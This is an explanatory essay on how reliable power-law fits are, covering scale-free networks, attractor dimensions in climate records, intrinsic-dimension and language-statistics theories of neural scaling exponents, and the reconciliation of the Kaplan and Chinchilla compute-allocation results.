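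The exponent matters in theories of how things spread. When α is below 3, the variance of the degrees grows without limit as the network grows. In *Rare and everywhere*, Holme (2019) describes the well-known result that infinite networks of this kind have no epidemic threshold, so even a weakly contagious disease can reach a large share of the population.

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied the method of Clauset and colleagues to 928 network data sets. They first converted each data set into one or more simple graphs, because many had several kinds of links or nodes. They then sorted the data sets by strength of evidence into overlapping categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

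| Category | Main requirement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not scale-free | Meets neither of the next two requirements | 49% |
| Super-weak | No rival beats the power law in at least half the graphs | 46% |
| Weakest | The power law passes the goodness-of-fit test in at least half the graphs | 29% |
| Weak | As "weakest", with at least 50 nodes above the cutoff | 19% |
| Strong | As "weak" and "super-weak", with an exponent between 2 and 3 | 10% |
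| Strongest | As "strong", but in at least 90% of the graphs | 4% |

A lognormal fitted at least as well as the power law in 88% of the data sets. That figure includes the 40% of data sets where the comparison was inconclusive, so it is not evidence that most networks are lognormal.

The mix of networks affected the percentages. Fungal and slime-mould growth patterns made up 28% of the collection, and none were scale-free. Excluding them raises the "weakest" share from 29% to 40%, but the "strongest" share only from 4% to 5%. Among technological networks, 28% reached "strong", while no social network did.

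Some of these requirements are lenient. With an exponent of 2.5, 50 nodes span only 1.1 decades, which is too narrow a range to exclude a lognormal. But the goodness-of-fit test is strict for large networks, because with enough nodes it will reject a power law because of a small and perhaps unimportant deviation.

### Defining a power law by its limit

That strictness was the main objection in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* by Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018). They argued that real processes are too messy to produce an exact power law above any cutoff. Even basic preferential attachment doesn't produce one. When each new node adds one link, the share of nodes with degree k is proportional to

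1/[k(k+1)(k+2)].

The local exponent is 1.8 at k = 1, 2.7 at k = 10 and 2.97 at k = 100. It approaches 3 but never reaches it, so at any fixed cutoff, a large enough sample would fail a test for an exact power law.

Voitalov and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, in which the share of nodes with degree above k is

P(k) = ℓ(k)·k^(−(α−1)).

The function ℓ(k) can take any form at small k, but it must vary slowly at large k, meaning that ℓ(tk)/ℓ(k) approaches 1 as k grows, for every fixed t. This definition concerns only the limit of infinite degree. The degree distribution produced by preferential attachment satisfies it, but a lognormal does not, because its local exponent keeps rising as k grows.

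They estimated the exponents with three methods that converge to the true value for any distribution in this class, given enough independent data. They classified a set of degrees as a power law if all three methods gave an α below 5, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Among 35 undirected networks, in which links have no direction, 49% qualified. Among 49 directed networks, 82% qualified for incoming or outgoing links, and 24% qualified for both.

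Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that no finite data set can test whether a distribution meets the broader definition. Their example is a variant of preferential attachment in which a node's chance of gaining a link grows as the 1.15th power of its degree. The limiting degree distribution is not a power law, but when the average degree is 4, the degrees don't noticeably deviate from a power law until the network has about 10^17 nodes.

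Their classification therefore can't reliably exclude a broad lognormal. Two of their three estimators give an α of about 2.6 for the lognormal tail with a σ of 4, well below their threshold of 5. With enough data from further out in the tail, the estimates would reveal the difference, but few networks are large enough.

The two studies used different collections of networks, so the gap between 29% and 49% does not isolate the effect of the definition. Still, a preferential-attachment network can fail Broido and Clauset's test and satisfy the other definition. Broido and Clauset test whether an exact power law describes the tail of the current network's degree distribution. The other definition concerns the degrees the network would have if it grew forever, which also depend on how it grows. Holme suggests keeping both ideas and giving them different names.

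Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, tested whether a network's finite size alone could explain the upper cutoff in its power law. They drew random subsets containing a quarter, half and three-quarters of each network's nodes, and checked whether the cutoff shifted with size as this explanation predicts. It did in many of about 200 networks, though often not in infrastructure, transport and social networks. This test is more informative than one fitted line, but every subset is smaller than the original network, so it gives no direct evidence about what would happen if the network grew.

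For questions such as epidemic thresholds, whether α is above or below 3 may matter more than whether the tail is a power law, and the fits are often unreliable on that point too. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted 3,440 sets of degrees from Broido and Clauset's collection with a version of the cutoff rule that can split a group of nodes with the same degree. In 9.9% of the fits, α could fall on either side of 3 depending on how much of one such group the fit included. Broido and Clauset's version keeps these groups whole, and the two versions put α on opposite sides of 3 in 10.6% of cases. For a network of physicists linked by co-authored papers, changing the range of cutoffs searched moved α from 4.0 to 7.0.

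## The dimension of a data set and the exponent it is said to explain

A distribution covers few decades when large values are rare. Similarly, high-dimensional data cover a narrow range of distances because even a huge sample contains few points close together. This affects AI scaling laws because one theory derives the exponent of a loss curve from the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. Photographs of one rigid object turned to different angles have an intrinsic dimension of three, even if each photograph has a thousand pixels and therefore a thousand coordinates. For text, the intrinsic dimension may be 50 or more.

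### Why high dimension leaves little range

Spread n points evenly through a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Each point has a share 1/n of the volume, which is a small cube with sides of n^(−1/d), so its nearest neighbour is roughly that far away. The sample shows no structure at smaller distances, and there is none beyond the width of the whole cube. The usable range is therefore about

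log₁₀(n)/d decades.

| Points | 2 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 90 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| One million | 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| One trillion | 6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.13 |

With a million points in 20 dimensions, the nearest neighbour is half the cube's width away. A range of 1.3 decades, the average in the survey of published fractals, would take 10^26 points. The formula leaves out constant factors that depend on the region's shape, but these don't change how quickly the range shrinks.

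### A climate attractor from a few hundred values

In the 1980s, researchers in several fields tried to measure the dimension of systems whose equations they did not know. A well-known claim about the ice ages came from *Is there a climatic attractor?* (Nicolis and Nicolis, 1984), which used oxygen isotopes in a deep-sea sediment core as a rough record of how much ice there was on Earth over the past million years. The paper looked for a low-dimensional attractor in this record. An attractor is the set of states that a system settles into, and if the climate had a low-dimensional one, a handful of equations might describe a million years of climate.

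The method has three steps:

1. Combine each value with m − 1 others at fixed delays, and treat the m values as the coordinates of one point.
2. Find the share of pairs of points that are closer than r. If it grows as r^D, the slope D of the log-log plot is the correlation dimension.
3. Repeat with a larger m. For random noise, D keeps rising. For an attractor, it levels off at the attractor's dimension.

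Their later account, *Nonlinear dynamic systems in the geosciences* (1991), reports that D levelled off at about 3.1 and that a climate model would therefore need at least four variables. It also estimates that prediction becomes impossible beyond about 30,000 years.

Peter Grassberger, who had helped to devise the method, disagreed. In *Do climatic attractors exist?* (1986), he found "no sign of such an attractor" in the worldwide record or in 7,000 years of yearly values for a local climate. He averaged the worldwide record over 5,000-year periods, which leaves only 200 values for one million years and 400 for two million.

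Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, later gave a simple limit on what a sample of a given size can show. A sample of n points contains about n²/2 pairs. If R is the width of the whole set, about (n²/2)·(r/R)^D of these pairs are closer than r. At least one pair has to remain at the bottom of the scaling range. For a range of one decade, r/R is 0.1, and ignoring the factor of one half gives

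D ≤ 2·log₁₀(n).

The limit amounts to requiring one decade of range. It is twice as high as the limit from the nearest-neighbour formula because the closest pair of points in a sample is much closer together than a typical pair of neighbours.

For 200 values, the limit is 4.6, so a dimension of 3.1 is allowed. This is weak support, because the slope at the bottom of the decade would depend on about 16 of the 19,900 pairs, and successive values in a climate record are not independent. Hong and Hong (1994), in *An Amendment to the Fundamental Limits on Dimension Calculations*, proposed a stricter minimum of √2·27.5^(D/2) points. For a dimension of 3.1 that is about 240, so 200 values are too few but 400 are enough.

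Interpolation can make a record look longer than it is. Samples from a core are rarely evenly spaced in time, so analysts often estimate the values in between. Turning 200 measured values into 600 would raise Eckmann and Ruelle's limit from 4.6 to 5.6 without adding information about the climate. It would also create close pairs of points that reflect the interpolation.

Running the same analysis on random noise is a better check than any of these formulas. In *Search for Finite Dimensional Attractors in Atmospheric Turbulence*, Weber, Talkner and colleagues measured the wind about 21 times a second for several days and collected roughly ten million values in each of four periods. The correlation dimension did not level off as they added coordinates, up to a maximum of 12. It was well below the value for an infinitely long random record, which could be mistaken for a sign of an attractor,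 but simulated noise of similar length fell short by about the same amount. They could rule out an attractor with a dimension below six, whereas two earlier studies of short-term wind and temperature data had reported dimensions of 7.3 and of 4 to 6.

Hydrologists made similar claims, reporting dimensions from about 0.5 to 10. Koutsoyiannis (2006), in *On the quest for chaotic attractors in hydrological processes*, calculated that even the longest rainfall and river records are far too short to recover such an attractor accurately. He also described a forecasting method from chaos theory that predicted the monthly flow of the Nile. The method worked equally well on artificial flows from a random model, so its success was not evidence that the river was chaotic.

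### From dimension to a loss exponent

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that the intrinsic dimension d determines how quickly a model's loss falls as it gains parameters. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the correct output is a smooth function of d variables, each between 0 and 1. Cut this space into small cubes with sides of length s. There are N = s^(−d) cubes.
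2. Approximate the function by a constant in each cube. The error is proportional to s, so the mean squared error is proportional to s², or N^(−2/d).
3. Use a linear function in each cube instead. This matches the slope of the true function and misses only its curvature, so the error is proportional to s². The mean squared error is then proportional to s⁴, or N^(−4/d).
4. Many neural networks use ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Such networks compute functions made of linear pieces. Assume that the number of pieces they can adjust independently is proportional to the number of parameters.
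5. Let d be the intrinsic dimension of the data instead of the number of raw inputs, because a network can learn to ignore variation that doesn't affect the output.

The predicted exponent is α ≈ 4/d. It also applies to a language model's loss above its floor, because a small error in the predicted probabilities raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error.

The first three steps are textbook mathematics, and the last two are conjecture. The theory predicts only that α is at least about 4/d, because the loss can fall faster if the true function is unusually simple.

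Halving s takes 2^d times as many parameters. Sharma and Kaplan use this to explain why loss curves stay straight over so many decades of model size. The loss of language models had followed a power law with an exponent of 0.076 over at least five decades. If that exponent equals 4/d, then d is about 53, and s shrinks by only 20% over those five decades.

This explanation makes the long straight line weaker evidence for the theory. Five decades of parameter count correspond to less than a tenth of a decade of s, a change of 20%, and almost any smooth function of s looks like a power law over that range. Suppose the loss were proportional to e^(4s) instead of s⁴, with s equal to 1 for the smallest model. Its local slope against model size would fall from 0.076 to 0.061 over the five decades, and a straight line on the log-log plot would typically differ from the curve by 0.6%.

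### Measuring the dimension from neighbours

To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan needed to measure d independently of the loss. They used the activations of trained networks, the internal signals a network produces for each input. Each input gives one point in a space with one coordinate per signal.

For each point, they found the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Call the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller one μ. If the points are evenly spread nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches out to the second. The chance that it lies in an inner ball μ times smaller is the ratio of their volumes, so

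share of points with a ratio above μ = μ^(−d).

This is a power-law tail with a known lower cutoff of 1, and d is its slope on a log-log plot, ignoring the minus sign.

In high dimensions, the ratios cluster just above 1. Half of them are below 1.41 when d is 2, below 1.035 when d is 20, and below 1.008 when d is 90. Among 10,000 points in 90 dimensions, the largest ratio is typically about 1.11, so the whole plot covers less than a twentieth of a decade.

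The statistical error can still be small, about 1% for 10,000 independent ratios. A larger problem is that the method assumes the density of points is uniform as far as the second neighbour, which in 90 dimensions is nearly as far away as the rest of the data. When Sharma and Kaplan tried the method on artificial data of known dimension, it was fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually gave too low a value above that.

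### Tests on artificial data and images

The first test of the theory used data whose dimension could be controlled. A "teacher" network with random settings computed a function of between 2 and 19 inputs. "Student" networks of different sizes learned to imitate it from an unlimited supply of examples. The students' losses gave α, and the activations in their last hidden layer gave d. The measured d matched 4/α closely.

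The match was worse when they used the number of inputs instead of the measured dimension, with a factor of about 5.5 instead of 4. The factor fell to 4.6 when they chose the most nonlinear teachers from a large random set. They suspect that random teachers don't make full use of their inputs, which would lower the true dimension. The improvement with more nonlinear teachers supports this, but the neighbour method may also have underestimated d.

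Two further tests are more convincing because line fitting alone would give no reason to expect their results. In the first, the loss was the size of the error raised to a power p. The theory predicts an exponent of 2p/d, and the students followed this as p varied. The second test added two functions of separate inputs, with measured dimensions of 3.0 and 5.3. The combined data had a dimension close to the sum, but a network can learn each function separately, so the theory predicts that the larger dimension alone sets the exponent, and the result matched this prediction.

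The evidence from images covers a narrower range. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, 4/α again agreed well with d. The networks had between about 5,400 and 70,000 parameters, a range of 1.1 decades, because larger ones would have started to memorise the training images. On three other image sets, the power laws were less clear.

Sharma and Kaplan chose the range for each fit automatically. Starting from the smallest network, they fitted a circle to the first three or more points on the log-log plot, and kept the number of points that gave the largest radius. This favours points that happen to line up, as does choosing the range with the smallest standard error.

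They also predicted that the power law holds up to larger models in higher dimensions, with the logarithm of the largest model size proportional to d. In their main test, they recorded the model size at which each loss curve reached 0.006, an arbitrary stand-in for the floor. The result matched the prediction, but it adds little evidence beyond the fitted exponents. A curve c·N^(−4/d) reaches 0.006 when log N equals (d/4)·log(c/0.006), so log N will be roughly proportional to d for any curves with exponents close to 4/d and similar values of c.

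### Where language parted from the prediction

For language, the exponent α is 0.076, so α ≈ 4/d implies a d of about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Using activations from the ends of 10,000 texts, they found a dimension of at least 90, which is consistent with the bound but not with α ≈ 4/d. The first layer gave values of 50 to 80, a range that includes 53, but they did not count this as a success because those activations may not reflect the data that matter for predicting the next token.

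The estimated dimension also depended on which points they compared. Among the 1,024 tokens of a single passage, it was about 7. With a dimension of 7, the formula would require α to be at least 0.57, far above the observed value. They concluded that a single dimension may not describe the data well.

The exponent is just as uncertain as the dimension. The value of 0.076 comes from a fit without a floor, while the theory concerns the loss above the floor. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, 4/α is about 12 instead of 53. The measured dimension of 90 is then more than seven times the prediction instead of less than twice.

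Both versions satisfy the bound, as would a dimension of 900. The language test could have failed only if the measured dimension had been too low, so passing it is weak evidence that dimension sets the exponent.

### An exponent from the statistics of text

A 2026 theory starts from properties of language that researchers can measure more directly. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, consider how the loss falls with the number of training tokens, P. Their derivation has four steps:

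1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the number of tokens n between them, roughly as n^(−β).
2. With P tokens of text, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn from correlations only up to the distance where n^(−β) equals P^(−1/2). That distance, the horizon, is P^(1/(2β)).
3. Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty falls toward a floor as n^(−γ).
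4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, the distance to the horizon limits the loss. The loss above the floor then falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

They measured β and γ for TinyStories, a set of simple AI-written stories, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then trained models from scratch on each to measure the exponent of the loss.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
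| β, from correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Distances used to fit β | 1 to 200 tokens | 1 to 32 tokens |
| γ, from the remaining uncertainty | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, shortest fit (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured exponent, longest fit (95% interval) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

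The agreement is good, and the theory has no adjustable parameters, but its inputs come from narrow ranges. On WikiText, the correlation plot bends at about 32 tokens, so the paper fits β to six points over the first 1.5 decades. It fits γ to just three points, because only the shortest contexts had clearly reached their limiting values. An error bar from three points would have been nearly meaningless, so the paper calculates it with a fourth point included. It explains, more explicitly than most papers on scaling laws, that this error bar represents the uncertainty from choosing the fitting window and is not a purely statistical error.

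The measured exponent also depends on the fitting window. On TinyStories, the middle of the interval falls from 0.186 when the fit uses the first five points of the loss curve to 0.162 when it uses the first twelve. With nine or more points, the interval excludes 0.185 but still overlaps the predicted range. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the theory to fail once the horizon approaches the longest context a model can read, which may explain the drift. The drift could also come from an ordinary bend in the loss curve.

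Their fits do not subtract a floor from the loss or from the remaining uncertainty. The test is still informative, because if the loss equals the uncertainty at the horizon, the local slope of the loss curve is the local slope of the uncertainty curve divided by 2β, whatever the curves' shapes. The agreement is therefore evidence that the horizon limits the loss, but not that either curve is a power law.

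The same mechanism also predicts that loss curves plotted separately for tokens with 1, 2, 3 or more preceding tokens will fall onto a single curve when rescaled using β and γ. When Cagnetta and colleagues tested this, the curves approximately matched, which supports the mechanism. For one type of model trained on TinyStories, however, the curves lined up best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. With that value, the formula would give an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.185.

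### Scaling laws without power laws in the data

The loss can follow a power law even when the data do not. Barkeshli and colleagues connected 8,192 nodes at random with about 53,000 links, so most nodes had close to 13 links. They generated sequences by following randomly chosen links from node to node, and trained small transformers to predict the next node. Nothing in these data follows a power law. The next node depends only on the current one, and correlations along the sequence decay exponentially.

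The loss above the floor still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data. The squared error of exponential curves was about 7 times that of power laws when model size varied, and 24 times when the amount of data varied. Counting how often each node follows each of the others would give an exponent of 1 for data. The transformers' exponent was lower, so the way a network learns also affects it.

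These results are consistent with the full formula of Cagnetta and colleagues, which gives the exponent as the smaller of γ/(2β) and the rate at which a model improves within its horizon. In the random sequences, one preceding node contains all the useful information, so a longer horizon brings no benefit and the exponent depends only on that rate, which the theory does not predict.

Another experiment by Barkeshli and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the theory. They trained two-layer transformers on ordinary web text and on text generated by progressively simpler language models. In the simplest model, each token depended only on the one before it. As the text became simpler, the exponent for model size changed steadily, but the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. If the data exponent for real text came from long-range correlations, removing them should have changed it, unless a different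 mechanism happened to give the same value for the simpler text. The two papers used different texts and treated the floor differently, so their exponents are not directly comparable.

### Whether a theory reduces the range needed

A narrow range of data is more useful when a theory predicts a specific exponent, because the data can then show that the theory is wrong. If d is 5, the predicted exponent is 0.4 when a function is approximated by constants and 0.8 when it is approximated by linear pieces. Ten points over one decade, with 5% scatter, give the slope to within about 0.02, which is enough to tell these apart. A slope of 0.6 would count against both predictions.

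Agreement between the predicted and fitted exponents is less informative, because a bending curve can have the predicted average slope over one decade. The theory can compensate for the narrow range only if evidence other than the fitted line supports it. Sharma and Kaplan have such evidence for their artificial data, from varying the loss and combining functions, but not for language. Cagnetta and colleagues have some for small models and contexts of a few tens of tokens.

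Even a correct theory may forecast poorly if its inputs are uncertain. For WikiText, the range within one standard error of the predicted exponent runs from 0.116 to 0.166. With a thousand times more data, the loss above the floor would fall by a factor of 2.2 at the low end of that range and 3.1 at the high end.

Unlike the line itself, however, a theory can indicate where the line should bend. On WikiText, correlations follow a different slope beyond about 32 tokens. If the horizon limits the loss, the exponent of the loss curve should also change once models have enough text to learn from correlations beyond that distance. Cagnetta and colleagues used training sets too small to reach that point.

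## Model size against compute: Kaplan and Chinchilla

The exponents in the last section describe how fast a model's loss falls. To divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text, a developer needs a different exponent. Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the same budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. If the best N grows as C^a, the best D grows as C^(1−a). *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) calls a the allocation exponent to distinguish it from the exponent of the loss.

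Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put a at 0.73. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 0.50. For a budget a thousand times larger, the two exponents give very different advice:

| | a = 0.73 | a = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model size | 155 times larger | 32 times larger |
| Best amount of text | 6.5 times more | 32 times more |

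Many developers acted on the larger exponent by building bigger and bigger models, most of which they trained on about 300 billion tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla rule gives about 20. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at a typical 2023 budget, switching to the Chinchilla rule cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 3.7. The saving is small at the budgets the 2020 study tested and grows at larger ones. The estimate assumes that developers had been following the older rule closely, but for many models the rule they used isn't publicly known.

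### How the two groups measured it

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary). They found the best model size at each compute budget and fitted a line on log-log axes, which gave a raw slope of 0.88. Nearly every run had used the same batch size (the amount of text processed between updates to the parameters). They knew this wasted compute, so they estimated how much each run would have needed with smaller batches. That correction lowered the slope to 0.73.

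Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods:

1. They took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each of 1,500 budgets, and recorded the size of the model that reached it. The exponent was 0.50.
2. They fixed nine budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. Plotting loss against model size for one budget gives an IsoFLOP curve, which is shaped like a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley and used its lowest point. The exponent was 0.49.
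3. They used the five-parameter loss formula. Replacing D with C/6N and minimising the loss gives a = β/(α + β), or 0.46.

The three methods share many of the same training runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be. It does show that the choice of fitting method explains little of the gap from 0.73.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The three methods gave estimates of 40 to 70 billion parameters for the best model size at the same compute budget. Chinchilla used that budget to train 70 billion parameters, the top of that range, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher.

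On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1%, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. It also predicted text better in every part of a large test collection, but Hoffmann and colleagues give this result less weight because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which is more likely to include some of the test passages.

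Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) and stored its parameters at higher precision during training. In a comparison at 680 million parameters, these changes clearly lowered the loss. Some of Chinchilla's lead may therefore come from these changes rather than its size.

If the lead came entirely from model size, the result would set an upper limit on the exponent. Suppose the curve of loss against model size at this budget is symmetric on a logarithmic axis. A 70-billion-parameter model then beats a 280-billion one only if the best size is below 140 billion. The first of the three methods gives a best size of 2.86 billion at 10^21 FLOP, so the best size at Gopher's budget is below 140 billion only if the exponent is below about 0.61. The test therefore counts against 0.73 but doesn't distinguish 0.46 from 0.60.

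Gopher was also smaller than the older law recommended. That law gives 4.68 billion parameters at 10^21 FLOP, and scaling this with an exponent of 0.73 gives about 480 billion at Gopher's budget. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two laws' recommendations directly in a smaller experiment. They spent 10^21 FLOP on each of two models, with 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters and otherwise matching settings, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss. This comparison is better controlled than the one between Gopher and Chinchilla, but its two models differ in size by less than a factor of two.

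These tests show which advice worked better, but not why a careful study of model sizes spanning six orders of magnitude found the wrong slope. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it toward the end of training. The 2020 study set the learning-rate schedule in every run for about 130 billion tokens, so losses measured early in a run came before the rate had fallen and made short training look worse than it was. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a looser version of this explanation, attributing the error to extrapolation from runs that had not finished training. Two studies since Hoffmann's have found that the schedule accounts for little of the gap.

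### The parameters left out of the count

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, started from the fact that the Chinchilla study counted embedding parameters and Kaplan and colleagues did not. Kaplan and colleagues had a sensible reason for leaving them out. When they plotted the loss of fully trained models against total parameters, models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves. Without embeddings, almost all of them fell on one line. But using the same count to decide how to divide a compute budget caused problems.

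Write N for all the parameters and n for those outside the embeddings. The argument has four steps.

**The missing share shrinks as models grow.** A model's width, w, is the number of signals it uses to represent each token. The embeddings contain about w numbers for every entry in the vocabulary, so they grow in proportion to w. The rest of the model has about 12·w² parameters per layer. If developers add layers in proportion to width, n grows as w³. The embeddings therefore grow as n^(1/3), and

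N = n + ω·n^(1/3).

Fitting this relation to the Chinchilla models, with the exponent left free, gave ω ≈ 47,500 and an exponent of 0.34, close to the expected 1/3.

**The true loss depends on N.** Assume that the Chinchilla formula is correct. In terms of n, it becomes

L = E + A/(n + ω·n^(1/3))^α + B/D^β.

A researcher who ignores embeddings also calculates compute as c = 6nD, so D = c/6n.

**The best size is no longer a power of compute.** Setting the derivative of L with respect to n to zero, with c fixed, gives

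c = K·n·(n + ω·n^(1/3))^((1+α)/β) / (n + (ω/3)·n^(1/3))^(1/β),

where K is a constant. On log-log axes this is a curve.

**The local slope depends on the model size.** Let g be the slope of log n against log c. Differentiating the last formula gives

1/g = 1 − (1/β)·(n^(2/3) + ω/9)/(n^(2/3) + ω/3) + ((1+α)/β)·(n^(2/3) + ω/3)/(n^(2/3) + ω).

The table evaluates this with α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, from a later refit of the Chinchilla formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

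| Parameters outside the embeddings | Embeddings' share of all parameters | Local slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0% | 0.51 |

At the small end, a tenfold increase in n raises the total only 2.2-fold, because the embeddings make up nearly all of the model. The effective exponent is α/3 instead of α, which gives a slope of β/(β + α/3), or 0.76. At the large end, n and N are nearly equal and the slope returns to β/(α + β), or 0.51. In between, the slope exceeds both limits. As the embeddings' share falls, the same percentage increase in n raises the total by a growing percentage, so the best n rises especially fast.

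Pearce and Song then simulated the 2020 study. They used the Chinchilla formula to generate training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings. They picked the best model at each compute budget and fitted a straight line. The slope was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones. Nothing in the simulated data had an exponent of 0.73, but the fit produced a value close to it by averaging over the crossover.

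They also trained five small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Five models over three-quarters of a decade are poor evidence for either exponent alone. The difference between the exponents is much better supported, because both come from the same training runs and only the counting differs.

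The two studies also reported different exponents for the loss, 0.057 without a floor and 0.155 with one. When Pearce and Song fitted their simulated data without a floor and without counting embeddings, the exponent fell from 0.155 to 0.066.

### Reproducing the gap by experiment

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) imitated Kaplan's 2020 setup, then changed one feature at a time until the exponent matched Chinchilla's. They did more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text, using models of 5 to 901 million parameters and 12 compute budgets spanning 3.3 orders of magnitude.

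| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | R-squared, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| Count the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.993 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.998 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.997 |

The last layer converts a model's internal signals into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out makes the largest model look 8% smaller and the smallest 94% smaller, so compute is badly underestimated at the small end of the plot but almost correct at the large end.

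Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. The 2020 study used 3,000 warmup steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, so its training should end long before the warmup does. Small models therefore had to train on extra text to get past the warmup. This raised the best amount of text at low compute budgets, so that amount appeared to grow more slowly with compute, and the best model size faster. Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup to one token per parameter.

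The third correction, which Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, lowered the exponent by only 0.03. The final setup reached 0.50 with a learning rate that never decayed after warmup. Pearce and Song also found little effect in their small models. They got 0.46 when they gave each model one long run and lowered the learning rate once, at the end, and 0.49 when they gave each model several runs of different lengths, so the correction slightly raised the exponent it was supposed to lower.

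The remaining gap came from optimizer settings. With the original batch size, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size and learning rate for each model, and also set how much the optimizer smooths its estimates from one step to the next. The line they then fitted to budgets of up to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP predicted Chinchilla's size to within 15%, although Chinchilla used more than 10,000 times as much compute.

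The result may be circular, because the settings were tuned on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla recommends, and this could favour models near that ratio. When each model's performance was estimated with settings chosen for its own ratio, the exponent changed by less than 0.032 and moved further from the 2020 value.

Their loss curves also show why the errors were hard to notice. The long warmup and large batches raised the losses of small models, while leaving the last layer out of the compute count understated the compute needed to train them. These errors nearly cancelled in a plot of loss against compute, so the curves from the flawed and fully corrected setups almost coincided, even though the flawed setup gave an exponent of 0.84 and the corrected one gave 0.50.

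### Where the two explanations differ

Both papers put the uncounted parameters first in their explanations, and both find that learning-rate decay matters little. Pearce and Song include these parameters in N because they treat them as part of the model's capacity. Porian and colleagues focus on how much arithmetic the parameters require. Looking up an embedding takes almost none, but the last layer calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. The models in the 2020 study used the same table of numbers for the embeddings and the last layer, so both approaches add roughly the same number of parameters. The two counts differ when a model has separate tables. The smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, for example, has 5.2 million parameters by their count and about 10 million in total.

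The two papers also disagree about how much else is needed. In Pearce and Song's simulation, counting alone raises the exponent from 0.50 to about 0.75, which leaves almost nothing for warmup to explain. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, counting the last layer closed less than half of the gap. The papers disagree partly because they started from different values. Pearce and Song were explaining the published value of 0.73, which already included a correction for batch size. Porian and colleagues started from the raw value of 0.88. When they kept the tuned optimizer but restored the long warmup and left out the last layer, they got 0.72, close to the published value.

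The steps in their table also aren't fixed shares of the gap, because the corrections interact and a different order could have given different steps. For example, a long warmup does more damage when small models are already training with batches that are too large. The experiments, which used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's, are better evidence about what happened in a real training setup, while the simulation better supports the claim that miscounting alone is enough to produce the gap, since its models had no warmup or optimizer to go wrong.

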